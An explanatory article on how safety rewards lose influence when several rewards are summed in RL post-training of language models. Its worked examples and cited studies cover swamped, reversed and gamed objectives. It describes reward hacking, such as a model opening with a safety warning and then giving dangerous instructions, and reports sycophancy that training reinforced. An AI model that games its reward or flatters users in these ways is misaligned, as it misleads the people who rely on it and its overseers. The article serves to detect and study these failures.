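# Detecting when a safety objective is swamped by higher-variance rewards

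## From several rewards to one update

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers want several things from an assistant, so they use several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its reward signals with a list of questions, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An objective is something the training should improve that has its own reward. Its assigned weight is the number developers multiply that reward by before adding it to the others.

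An objective's influence, meaning how strongly its reward actually affects the update, can be close to zero even when its weight in the sum is large. This is easy to miss because the total reward can still rise. Suppose a team finds its model too willing to help with dangerous requests, so it adds a harmlessness reward with three times the weight of any other. The total reward climbs for days, but the model the team ships is no safer than its predecessor, because the differences that decided which responses became more likely came almost entirely from the other rewards. OpenAI gave a broadly similar explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, saying that other changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

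### What a reward changes

A rule-based reward is a program that applies a fixed test. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes two such rewards. The accuracy reward checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs generated code against test cases. The format reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between the prescribed tags. Helpfulness and harm are harder to test with a program, so developers train a reward model to score them. This is a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score.

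Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the usual method. Human annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and the reward model learns scores that predict their choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $R$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. A reward model that scored every response 100 points higher would fit the annotators' choices equally well, so a harmlessness score of 4 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek instead trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labeled safe or unsafe. These labels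 give the score a fixed meaning, but the update still discards that meaning.

The reason lies in the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that its average reward rises fastest. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. A rollout is one response sampled from the model during training. As Shen and colleagues derive it, the gradient of the average reward $J$ is

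$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes rollout $y$ more likely. The training program computes this term for each rollout, multiplies it by the rollout's reward, and averages the results. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes this average.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the gradient. That average is zero because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one whatever the parameters are, so no update can make them all more likely. In a finite sample of rollouts, the constant still adds some noise, so practical algorithms first subtract a baseline from each reward. The remainder, called the advantage, measures how much better a rollout scored than the average it is compared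 with. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, with a larger change when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

### The sum and the advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from a group: the rollouts that the model produces for one prompt. When there are several objectives, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developers generally add up the rewards and apply GRPO to the result. With assigned weights, the two steps are

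$$R_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r_{k,j} \qquad\qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $r_{k,j}$ is the reward of rollout $j$ on objective $k$, $w_k$ is the assigned weight of that objective, $n$ is the number of objectives, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, $R_j$ is the total for rollout $j$ and $A_j$ is its advantage. The mean and the standard deviation run over the group.

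Suppose harmlessness has a weight of 10, and all four rollouts in a group earn a harmlessness reward of 1. Each total rises by 10 and so does the mean, so subtracting the mean cancels the increase. If all four rollouts had been harmful and earned 0, the harmlessness reward would also have contributed nothing to that group's update, whether its weight was 10 or 10,000. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, and that a group of equal scores adds nothing to the gradient however many of its rollouts were wrong. If the totals are all equal, the standard deviation is also zero and the fraction is undefined. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to zero in that case.

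Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. For example, Liu and colleagues point out that with two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same pair of advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Some variants of GRPO omit this division. Because the division comes after the rewards are added, it scales every objective's contribution to a group by the same factor, so it cannot correct an imbalance between them. To address this, Liu and colleagues propose per-reward normalisation, which centres and scales each reward within the group before adding them.

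Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a critic, an additional network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token, or word fragment. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO has no critic and gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Using a critic as the baseline does not keep the objectives separate if it is trained on the summed reward, because it then predicts the sum.

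Many training runs also include a KL penalty for drifting away from the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) In PPO, developers usually subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, which adds one more term to the summed reward. Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, so in GRPO it does not enter the advantage. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used training library, describes the term as inessential for GRPO and commonly omitted.

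The penalty cannot replace a safety objective, because it slows the learning of good refusal behavior that the starting model lacked as much as it slows the loss of good refusal behavior it already had. The reference model may also change during training. When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

### Where objectives merge

Objectives merge most visibly in the weighted sum of rewards for a single response. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls this sum the dominant practical workaround when no one model maximises every reward at once, as is generally the case. According to the paper, the sum is sensitive to the scale of each reward, combines scores that have no common calibration, and produces gradients that interfere with one another. The sum also loses information. Under equal weights, a response that earns 1 for helpfulness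 and 0 for harmlessness has the same total as one that earns 0 and 1, so the update then treats them alike. A team can still log the separate rewards before adding them.

Merging rewards inside a reward model leaves no such record. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two replies in some conversations and the more harmful of two in others. They then trained one reward model on the mixture. The main dataset held about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. They trained the assistant on the reward model's single score, minus a very small KL penalty. With this design, harmlessness has no assigned weight to inspect or change. Its influence depends on the mix of comparison data and on how far apart the reward model scores safe and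 unsafe replies.

*Pragma-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, calls a reward model with a single output a "black box" and proposes one with separate outputs for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The separate outputs show the score for each objective, but the policy (the model in training) still learns from a single weighted score.

Objectives can also merge across a batch, the set of prompts behind one update. In *DeepSeek-R1* each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and receives the corresponding reward. A response to a safety prompt therefore never has to trade harmlessness against the helpfulness score. The trade happens later, when the training program averages the gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient from prompts of kind $i$, and a batch contains $M$ kinds in equal numbers, the update follows

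$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i$$

and kinds of prompt with much larger gradients dominate it, as Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, explain. Within a safety group, the harmlessness reward may correlate perfectly with the advantage and still have little effect on the model. For this reason influence needs two measures: a reward's correlation with the advantage, which suits a sum within one response, and its share of the gradient, which also works across a batch. The lever differs too. Anthropic's researchers, whose early models had become too evasive, shifted the balance by training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts.

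A single run can combine these arrangements. DeepSeek sorted its general prompts by dataset and added a language-consistency reward (the proportion of words in the target language) to the reward on both reasoning and general prompts.

### Swamped, saturated, reversed and gamed

An identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to define what can happen to an objective during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive it for language models. Give every response a score $s$ for some trait, and let $\omega$ be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. As long as the score of a given response stays fixed, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

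$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The covariance is positive if responses that gained probability tended to score high on the trait and negative if they tended to score low. It is zero if the trait does not vary. Soubki and colleagues study traits that no reward targets, but the identity holds for any trait. It applies separately to the harmlessness reward and to actual harmlessness, which are two different scores of the same response and can diverge.

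| Condition | The objective's own reward | The behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamped | Barely improves, though well below its maximum | Still needs improvement | Half the rollouts comply with dangerous requests, but differences in helpfulness decide which ones the update favours |
| Saturated | Hardly varies, near its maximum | Already good on the training prompts | Nearly every rollout declines the dangerous requests |
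| Reversed | Falls | Gets worse | Compliant answers score so much higher on helpfulness that refusals become rarer |
| Gamed | Rises | Does not improve | The model opens with a safety warning that the reward model scores highly, then gives the dangerous instructions |

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are summed, one with high variance can dominate the advantage, and it gives a formula for each reward's correlation with the advantage. Harmlessness stays roughly where it was if the dominant reward is unrelated to it, but training reduces harmlessness if the two conflict.

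An objective has lost its influence through saturation only if its reward is both high and nearly constant within groups. Wu and colleagues note that advantages approach zero both when a model almost always succeeds and when it almost never does. A harmlessness reward that every rollout earns and one that no rollout earns are therefore equally flat, and can be distinguished only by their average. Wang and colleagues measure saturation by how close the mean reward over a batch comes to its upper bound, but they observe that an objective near that bound can keep substantial influence if its reward still varies within groups. For example, if one of sixteen rollouts in a group is harmful and all sixteen score equally on everything else, the harmful one gets an advantage of about −3.9, a strong push against it.

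An objective is gamed when training exploits a flaw in its reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that this may raise scores without improving behaviour in the eyes of human evaluators. Such exploitation is usually called reward hacking, but the literature uses the term loosely. Ichihara and colleagues define it as overfitting to a misspecified reward model, then also apply it to cases where GRPO improves one objective and neglects another, which is swamping. The distinction matters because giving an objective a larger weight may fix swamping, but it strengthens the incentive to exploit a flawed reward.

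In all four conditions the total reward can climb steadily, because the total is what the update raises. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of 3. Over a run, average helpfulness rises from 2 to 5 while average harmlessness falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The total rises from 4.4 to 6.8, so a team that watches only the total sees a gain of more than half. The training library Swift logs this weighted overall average as "reward" and the statistics for each reward function under separate names. Those separate curves would show the fall in harmlessness here, but they would not reveal a gamed objective, because its own reward rises along with the total.

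## Why variance and not the assigned weight sets influence

If a team switches its helpfulness score from a 0–1 scale to a 0–5 scale, every difference in helpfulness counts five times as much in the total reward unless the team also divides the weight by five. A weight therefore means little without the scale of the reward it multiplies. Putting all rewards on the same scale does not give them equal influence, because the update depends on differences between rollouts. A reward that gives almost every rollout 0.9 will affect the update less than one that uses the whole scale, even if both have the same weight.

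A reward's influence depends on its assigned weight times its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which is the typical distance between a rollout's reward and the average. Developers usually choose the weight once, but the standard deviation depends on the model and changes as it learns. For example, if a harmlessness reward gives 1 to a safe rollout and 0 to a harmful one, and a fraction $p$ of the rollouts is safe, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 when half the rollouts are safe and 0.1 when 99 in 100 are, so the reward loses four fifths of its influence while its weight stays the same. Its influence is just as small when only 1 in 100 rollouts is safe.

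### The correlation between a reward and the advantage

The formula that Ichihara and colleagues give for a reward's correlation with the advantage takes a few lines to derive. In this section, let $r_i$ be one of the rewards, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, let $R$ be the total reward, with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and let $A$ be the advantage, all for responses to a single prompt. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means.

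GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the mean from the total and dividing by $\sigma_R$. Subtracting a constant leaves a covariance unchanged, and dividing one of the two quantities by $\sigma_R$ divides the covariance by $\sigma_R$. To turn a covariance into a correlation, one divides it by both standard deviations. The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so only $\sigma_i$ is left to divide by:

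$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, R)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_R}$$

Ichihara and colleagues state this for a plain sum of rewards. With assigned weights, the total is $\sum_k w_k r_k$, and its covariance with $r_i$ is the sum of the separate covariances, each times its weight. Writing $\rho_{ij}$ for the correlation between rewards $i$ and $j$ gives

$$\operatorname{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{w_i\sigma_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\sigma_j\,\rho_{ij}}{\sigma_R} \qquad\qquad \sigma_R^2 = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} w_k\sigma_k\, w_l\sigma_l\,\rho_{kl}$$

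These formulas multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its reward, so doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the standard deviation. A large weight on a reward with a standard deviation near zero has almost no effect.

Suppose safety and helpfulness are uncorrelated rewards, each with a weight of 1, and their standard deviations are 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.10$, so the correlation with the advantage is 1/5.10, or 0.20, for safety and 5/5.10, or 0.98, for helpfulness. Because the rewards are uncorrelated, squaring each correlation gives that reward's share of the advantage's variance, which is about 4% for safety and 96% for helpfulness. Ichihara and colleagues simulated two rewards with these standard deviations and found that the advantage followed the high-variance reward, while the other had a negligible effect.

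Doubling the safety weight raises safety's figure only to 0.37. The team would have to multiply the original weight by five to give both objectives equal influence.

| Safety weight | Correlation between safety and helpfulness | Safety's correlation with the advantage | Helpfulness's correlation with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
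| 1 | −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

Normalising each reward separately would set both standard deviations to 1, which would give the equal figures in the third row without changing either weight from 1.

### When safety and helpfulness conflict

Ichihara and colleagues describe a reward's correlation with the total as the ratio of the reward's standard deviation to the total's. This is right only when the rewards are uncorrelated. Safety and helpfulness often conflict, since the most detailed answer to a dangerous question tends to be the most harmful. When they do, the other terms in the formula can outweigh safety's own term.

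With a correlation of −0.3 between the two rewards, safety's own term in the numerator is $1 \times 1 = 1$, and the term from helpfulness is $1 \times 5 \times (-0.3) = -1.5$. The sum is −0.5. Dividing by the total's standard deviation, now 4.80, gives −0.10. Rollouts that score well on safety get slightly below-average advantages, so the update makes them less likely, even though the safety reward still has the same weight as helpfulness.

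For two rewards, the sign changes where the two terms cancel:

$$\rho = -\frac{w_s\,\sigma_s}{w_h\,\sigma_h}$$

where $s$ stands for safety and $h$ for helpfulness. In the example the turning point is −1/5, or −0.2. If helpfulness had a standard deviation of 50, it would be −0.02, and a conflict too weak for most teams to notice would be enough to reverse safety. Helpfulness is in no such danger. Its own turning point would be a correlation of −5, and no correlation goes below −1.

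A reversed safety reward still has an effect. Without it, safety's correlation with the advantage would be −0.30 (fifth row of the table), so the reward removes about two thirds of the pressure against safety. If the team doubles the reward's weight, the correlation becomes +0.10 and safety starts to improve. A team that sees harmlessness fall during training might conclude that the harmlessness reward is useless and drop it, which could make the decline worse.

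A positive correlation between the rewards can instead make the safety reward look more influential than it is. At +0.3, safety's correlation with the advantage is 0.46, but it would be 0.30 with no safety reward at all, because helpful responses also tend to be safe. The correlation with the advantage shows whether the update favours safe responses, but one has to look at $w_s\sigma_s$ on its own to find out how much of that comes from the safety reward.

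### How far each objective moves

An objective's correlation with the advantage describes which rollouts an update favours. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) connects this to the change in the objective's average reward. The paper analyses an idealised update that, for each prompt, maximises average total reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current response distribution. The penalty has coefficient $1/\eta$, so a larger step size $\eta$ weakens it. The resulting update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the response's total reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

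When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta R}$ is close to $1 + \eta R$. After rescaling, the probability of a response has changed by a factor of about $1 + \eta(R - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average total. The average of $r_i$ therefore changes by $\eta$ times the average of $r_i(R - \bar{R})$, which is a covariance:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[r_i] = \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_i, R) + O(\eta^2)$$

With many prompts, the covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. The $O(\eta^2)$ term is an error that shrinks with the square of the step size, which is why Lu and Jiang call the result a first-order covariance law. The law describes sufficiently small steps. It may not hold for large ones, and it doesn't necessarily predict where training ends up after thousands of updates.

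They show that the same law holds when another score, such as the advantage, replaces $R$, provided the model can adjust the probability of every response separately and takes a natural gradient step (one that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities). The advantage has a standard deviation of 1, so its covariance with a reward is the reward's standard deviation times the correlation from the table. In the example without conflict, one update raises average safety by $0.20\eta$ and average helpfulness by $5 \times 0.98\eta = 4.9\eta$. Helpfulness therefore gains 25 times as much as safety, which is the ratio of their variances. If the standard deviations stayed constant, safety would have gained 0.2 points, a fifth of its standard deviation, by the time helpfulness had gained 5 points, a full standard deviation.

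Lu and Jiang illustrate a conflict with a prompt to which the model gives just two responses. Suppose that a careful answer earns 2 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and a reckless answer earns 0 and 10. If the model gives each half the time, the standard deviations are again 1 and 5, but the rewards are now perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −1. The reckless answer's total is 8 points higher. In this setting the covariance has a simple form,

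$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_s, R) = p(1-p)\,(2 - 0)\,(2 - 10)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the reckless answer. At $p = 0.5$ it equals −4. With a step size of 0.01, the law gives a fall in average safety of 0.04, and the exact calculation gives the same figure to three decimal places. Each update adds $8 \times 0.01 = 0.08$ to the logarithm of the odds of the reckless answer, and after 50 updates the model gives that answer 98% of the time. The average total has meanwhile risen from 6 to almost 10.

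In the same example, the first-order law fails at a step size of 1. The predicted fall in average safety is 4 points, but the average starts at 1 and cannot drop below 0. A covariance near zero is also not always reassuring. After the 50 small updates, the covariance has shrunk from −4 to about −0.3 because the model now gives few careful answers, so average safety has little further to fall.

The covariance depends on the current model's responses, so its sign can change during a run. Lu and Jiang point to one of their own runs, in which accuracy on mathematics problems first improved and then got worse under the same summed reward. A team therefore cannot rely on a correlation between two rewards measured on the starting model's responses to hold later in training.

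In a real language model, the probabilities do not change independently. An update on one prompt changes the responses to others, and a change that makes answers more detailed in general may make them more harmful on prompts that were not in the batch. GRPO also uses clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has changed by more than a set ratio. Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves despite clipping if what clipping removes from the update is small compared with the objective's margin of improvement. Their condition for a full network depends on the gradients of the objectives as well as the covariance of rewards, so a positive covariance is good evidence that an objective will improve but no guarantee.

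### Traits that no reward targets

The Price equation does not rely on the idealised update. It uses $\omega$, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and replacing $\omega$ with Lu and Jiang's approximate factor $1 + \eta(R - \bar{R})$ gives their law. When $\omega$ comes from the model itself, the equation is exact for any trait that depends only on the text, whatever the optimiser, the clipping or the effects of other prompts. But $\omega$ can be calculated only after the update, so the equation can explain a change but not forecast it from the rewards.

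Soubki and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, a trait with an assigned weight of zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions in which the prompt reported another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no suggestions. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. They measured sycophancy on a separate set of 512 questions by changing a wrong suggestion and checking how far the model's answers shifted with it.

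Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. During training, agreeing with the suggestion was a good way to be correct, so agreement covaried with the reward and became more common. The running total of the covariances between $\omega$ and the trait closely matched the sycophancy measured in separately sampled responses.

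They also built a simplified model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. They kept the reward function the same and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with the hidden quality that earned reward. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. If no response had the trait at the start, it could not spread. The same limit applies to safe behavior, since an update cannot reinforce a refusal that the model never produces.

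A covariance gives the total change in a trait but does not identify what in the training caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, starts from this problem and introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers argue that such measurements give people a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread, and they report checking the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Splitting safety's covariance into a part from its own reward and a part from helpfulness, as in the worked example, is a very simple case of this kind of decomposition.

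### Low variance and slow learning

If there is only one reward, its covariance with the total is its own variance. Under the covariance law, the reward therefore rises at a rate proportional to its variance. Two papers established related results for single rewards before Lu and Jiang.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper limit on the gradient for one prompt. If $V$ is the average reward on the prompt and rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

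$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V \rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, the limit falls to a quarter. The average reward itself does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient can vanish even when the model is doing badly. The paper names a case that matters for safety: training that tries to reverse an existing behavior. A model that almost always complies with dangerous requests produces responses with nearly the same low reward, and the update has little to work with.

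Adam, the usual optimiser, does not correct this. It rescales small gradients, but it works on the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the other prompts. The effect appeared in experiments with GPT-2 and T5-base, two older language models, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a reward standard deviation near zero and a low average reward, and reinforcement learning had a limited effect on the rewards for these prompts. A higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. A short phase of supervised training on good example responses helped, because supervised training does not need the model's own responses to differ. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning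 to reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all prompts.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the result from a single gradient to the course of training. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

$$\big(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\big)^{-1/3}$$

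so a thousandfold lower variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. The paper proves, for a simplified model that stores a separate parameter for each response, that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly teaches faster. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed. A harmlessness reward model with an excellent benchmark score may thus still have very little influence in training, if it gives all the responses that the model actually produces nearly the same score. The variance also depends on the model in training, so a reward model that works well for one language model may be nearly flat for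 another.

Neither paper deals with a sum of rewards, so their limits must be applied to one with care. If the theorem's single reward is taken to be the total, the variance in the formula is that of the total, which is 26 in the worked example and comes almost entirely from helpfulness. Training as a whole can then proceed quickly while safety barely moves, and this can be detected only from the covariance of safety with the total, not from the theorem. In addition, a small standard deviation guarantees a small gradient, but a large one does not guarantee a large gradient, because the variation may be only noise.

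### Dominance and noise

A helpfulness reward may have a high standard deviation because some responses really are much more helpful than others, or because the scoring is erratic. Either cause would produce the 0.20 and 0.98 in the worked example, but the two harm safety in different ways and need different fixes.

Real differences in helpfulness dominate the expected gradient, the update that training would make if it could average over unlimited rollouts. Sampling more rollouts therefore only brings the actual update closer to one that mostly improves helpfulness. If the more helpful responses are also less safe, a larger sample makes the decline in safety more certain.

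When real differences in helpfulness are unrelated to safety, they harm safety less directly. In Lu and Jiang's idealised update, the covariance between safety and the total reward before it is divided by its standard deviation is 1, whether helpfulness has a standard deviation of 5 or 50. A larger standard deviation makes helpfulness change faster, but safety changes as it would alone. In practice, training limits the overall size of each update, which shrinks the safety part along with the rest. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, many teams cap the length of the gradient, and the learning rate must be low enough to keep the fastest-changing objective stable.

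Noise in the scores, by contrast, does not change the expected direction of the policy gradient. Suppose a judge model gives the same response a 3 on one reading and an 8 on the next. The random part of the score is unrelated to the response, so its contribution to the gradient averages out to zero, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average. But each update uses a limited number of rollouts, and the noise raises the scores of some of them by chance. Razin and colleagues warn against confusing the variance of the reward across responses with the variance of the gradient estimate from one sample to the next.

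If the two rewards in the worked example are independent and normally distributed, and all of the variation in helpfulness is noise, safety's true correlation with the advantage is 0.20. In about 31% of groups of eight rollouts, however, the observed correlation is negative, so those groups push against safety. With sixteen rollouts per group, this falls to about 23%. Summing the covariances from 64 groups of eight gives the wrong sign in fewer than one batch in 10,000. Larger samples therefore correct wrong signs caused by noise, but not those caused by a real conflict between the rewards.

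Noise weakens the push towards safety in GRPO even when the sample is very large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which noise increases. In this example, the push shrinks from 1 to 0.20, so the steps are small, though still in the right direction.

Ichihara and colleagues interpret their theorem as showing that GRPO optimises high-variance rewards and ignores the others, which fits cases where the variance reflects real differences between rollouts. In their simplest experiment, though, three rewards share the same underlying averages and differ mainly in the amount of random noise around them, so a failure to learn the less noisy rewards is mostly evidence about noise. If a team's judge gives varying scores, scoring the same rollouts twice can show whether the variance comes from real differences or noise, because any difference between the two scores must be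 noise.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Ichihara and colleagues also derive the correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. They get the same result as for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cannot change any objective's share within a group.

Dividing by each group's standard deviation can make a considerable difference across groups. Suppose half the prompts in a batch are like the worked example, with standard deviations of 1 for safety and 5 for helpfulness. On the other half, all rollouts are equally helpful and only safety varies, again with standard deviation 1. Without the division, the average covariance with the advantage is 1 for safety and 12.5 for helpfulness. With the division, the covariances shrink by a factor of 5.1 in groups where both rewards vary and stay the same where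 only safety varies, so the averages become 0.60 for safety and 2.45 for helpfulness. The ratio of helpfulness to safety falls from 12.5 to about 4, with no change to the weights.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps safety if a team includes prompts on which the other rewards hardly vary, but it can also amplify trivial differences. If all the rollouts in a group are safe and equally helpful, and their safety scores differ by a few thousandths because of their wording, the division scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1. The group then influences the model as much as a group with real violations. A high correlation between safety and the advantage in such groups therefore doesn't show whether the model is getting safer.

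Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, take a more favourable view of variance. They regard a high variance as a sign of a strong learning signal and a low variance as a sign of noise, and propose to weight objectives accordingly. Their method uses per-reward normalisation and then combines the results with weights proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$:

$$A^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_k}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

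Here $A_k$ is the normalised reward for objective $k$. Multiplying it by $\sigma_k$ undoes the scaling, so the numerator is the weighted total minus its mean. DVAO therefore gives each objective the same share within a group as the plain sum does. Only the denominator differs. In the worked example, DVAO divides by 6, while GRPO divides by 5.10 when the rewards are uncorrelated and by 4.80 when their correlation is −0.3. This makes DVAO's updates smaller than GRPO's, especially in groups where the objectives conflict.

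On five mathematics benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues report that a model averaged 42.2% accuracy when trained with DVAO and 39.0% when trained on the plain sum. Training with DVAO also kept more responses within the length limit. The shares within each group are identical, so the improvement, if it is more than chance, must come from the size of the updates and the balance between groups. This result does not show that a low-variance objective deserves less influence. A harmlessness reward that fails one rollout in a hundred has a standard deviation of 0.1 because violations are rare, and those rare violations may be what the developers most want to remove.

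## Experiments in which one reward crowds out another

Researchers first met this problem in agents that play video games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) notes that a point in Atari's Pong is worth 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. The standard agent of the time clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which taught it to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones. The paper proposed PopArt, which normalises the agent's learning targets using a running mean and standard deviation. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) then trained one agent on 57 Atari games at once. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the agent's median score with unclipped rewards was 0.3% without PopArt and 107% with it. With clipped rewards, it was 60%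 without PopArt and 111% with it. Clipping alone had not balanced the games, because they also differ in how often they give rewards and in how well the agent already plays them. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that Atari researchers came to prefer a different method, a function that compresses large values.

Each Atari game had its own reward, much as safety prompts and helpfulness prompts in the same batch can each have their own. The language-model experiments below instead add together several rewards for the same response. They use ordinary objectives such as readability, format and length, which are quick to score, so it is fairly easy to see which objective gained and which lost.

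### Noise in a bandit, conflict in translation

A bandit is a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Ichihara and colleagues used 50 arms and three rewards. All three rewards depend on the same hidden value of the arm, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. They subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one so that these two conflict. With groups of eight, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while normalising each reward separately found a good policy sooner.

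The same arm is best on all three rewards, so the difficulty here comes from noise, not from conflict between the rewards. While the agent still picks arms at random, the correlation between the advantage and the arm's hidden value works out at about 0.30 under GRPO and 0.91 under per-reward normalisation.

The objectives do conflict in the translation experiments. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The total reward was the plain sum of BLEURT, a learned metric of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which rates how easy Japanese text is to read. GRPO training raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability score on new texts from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60.

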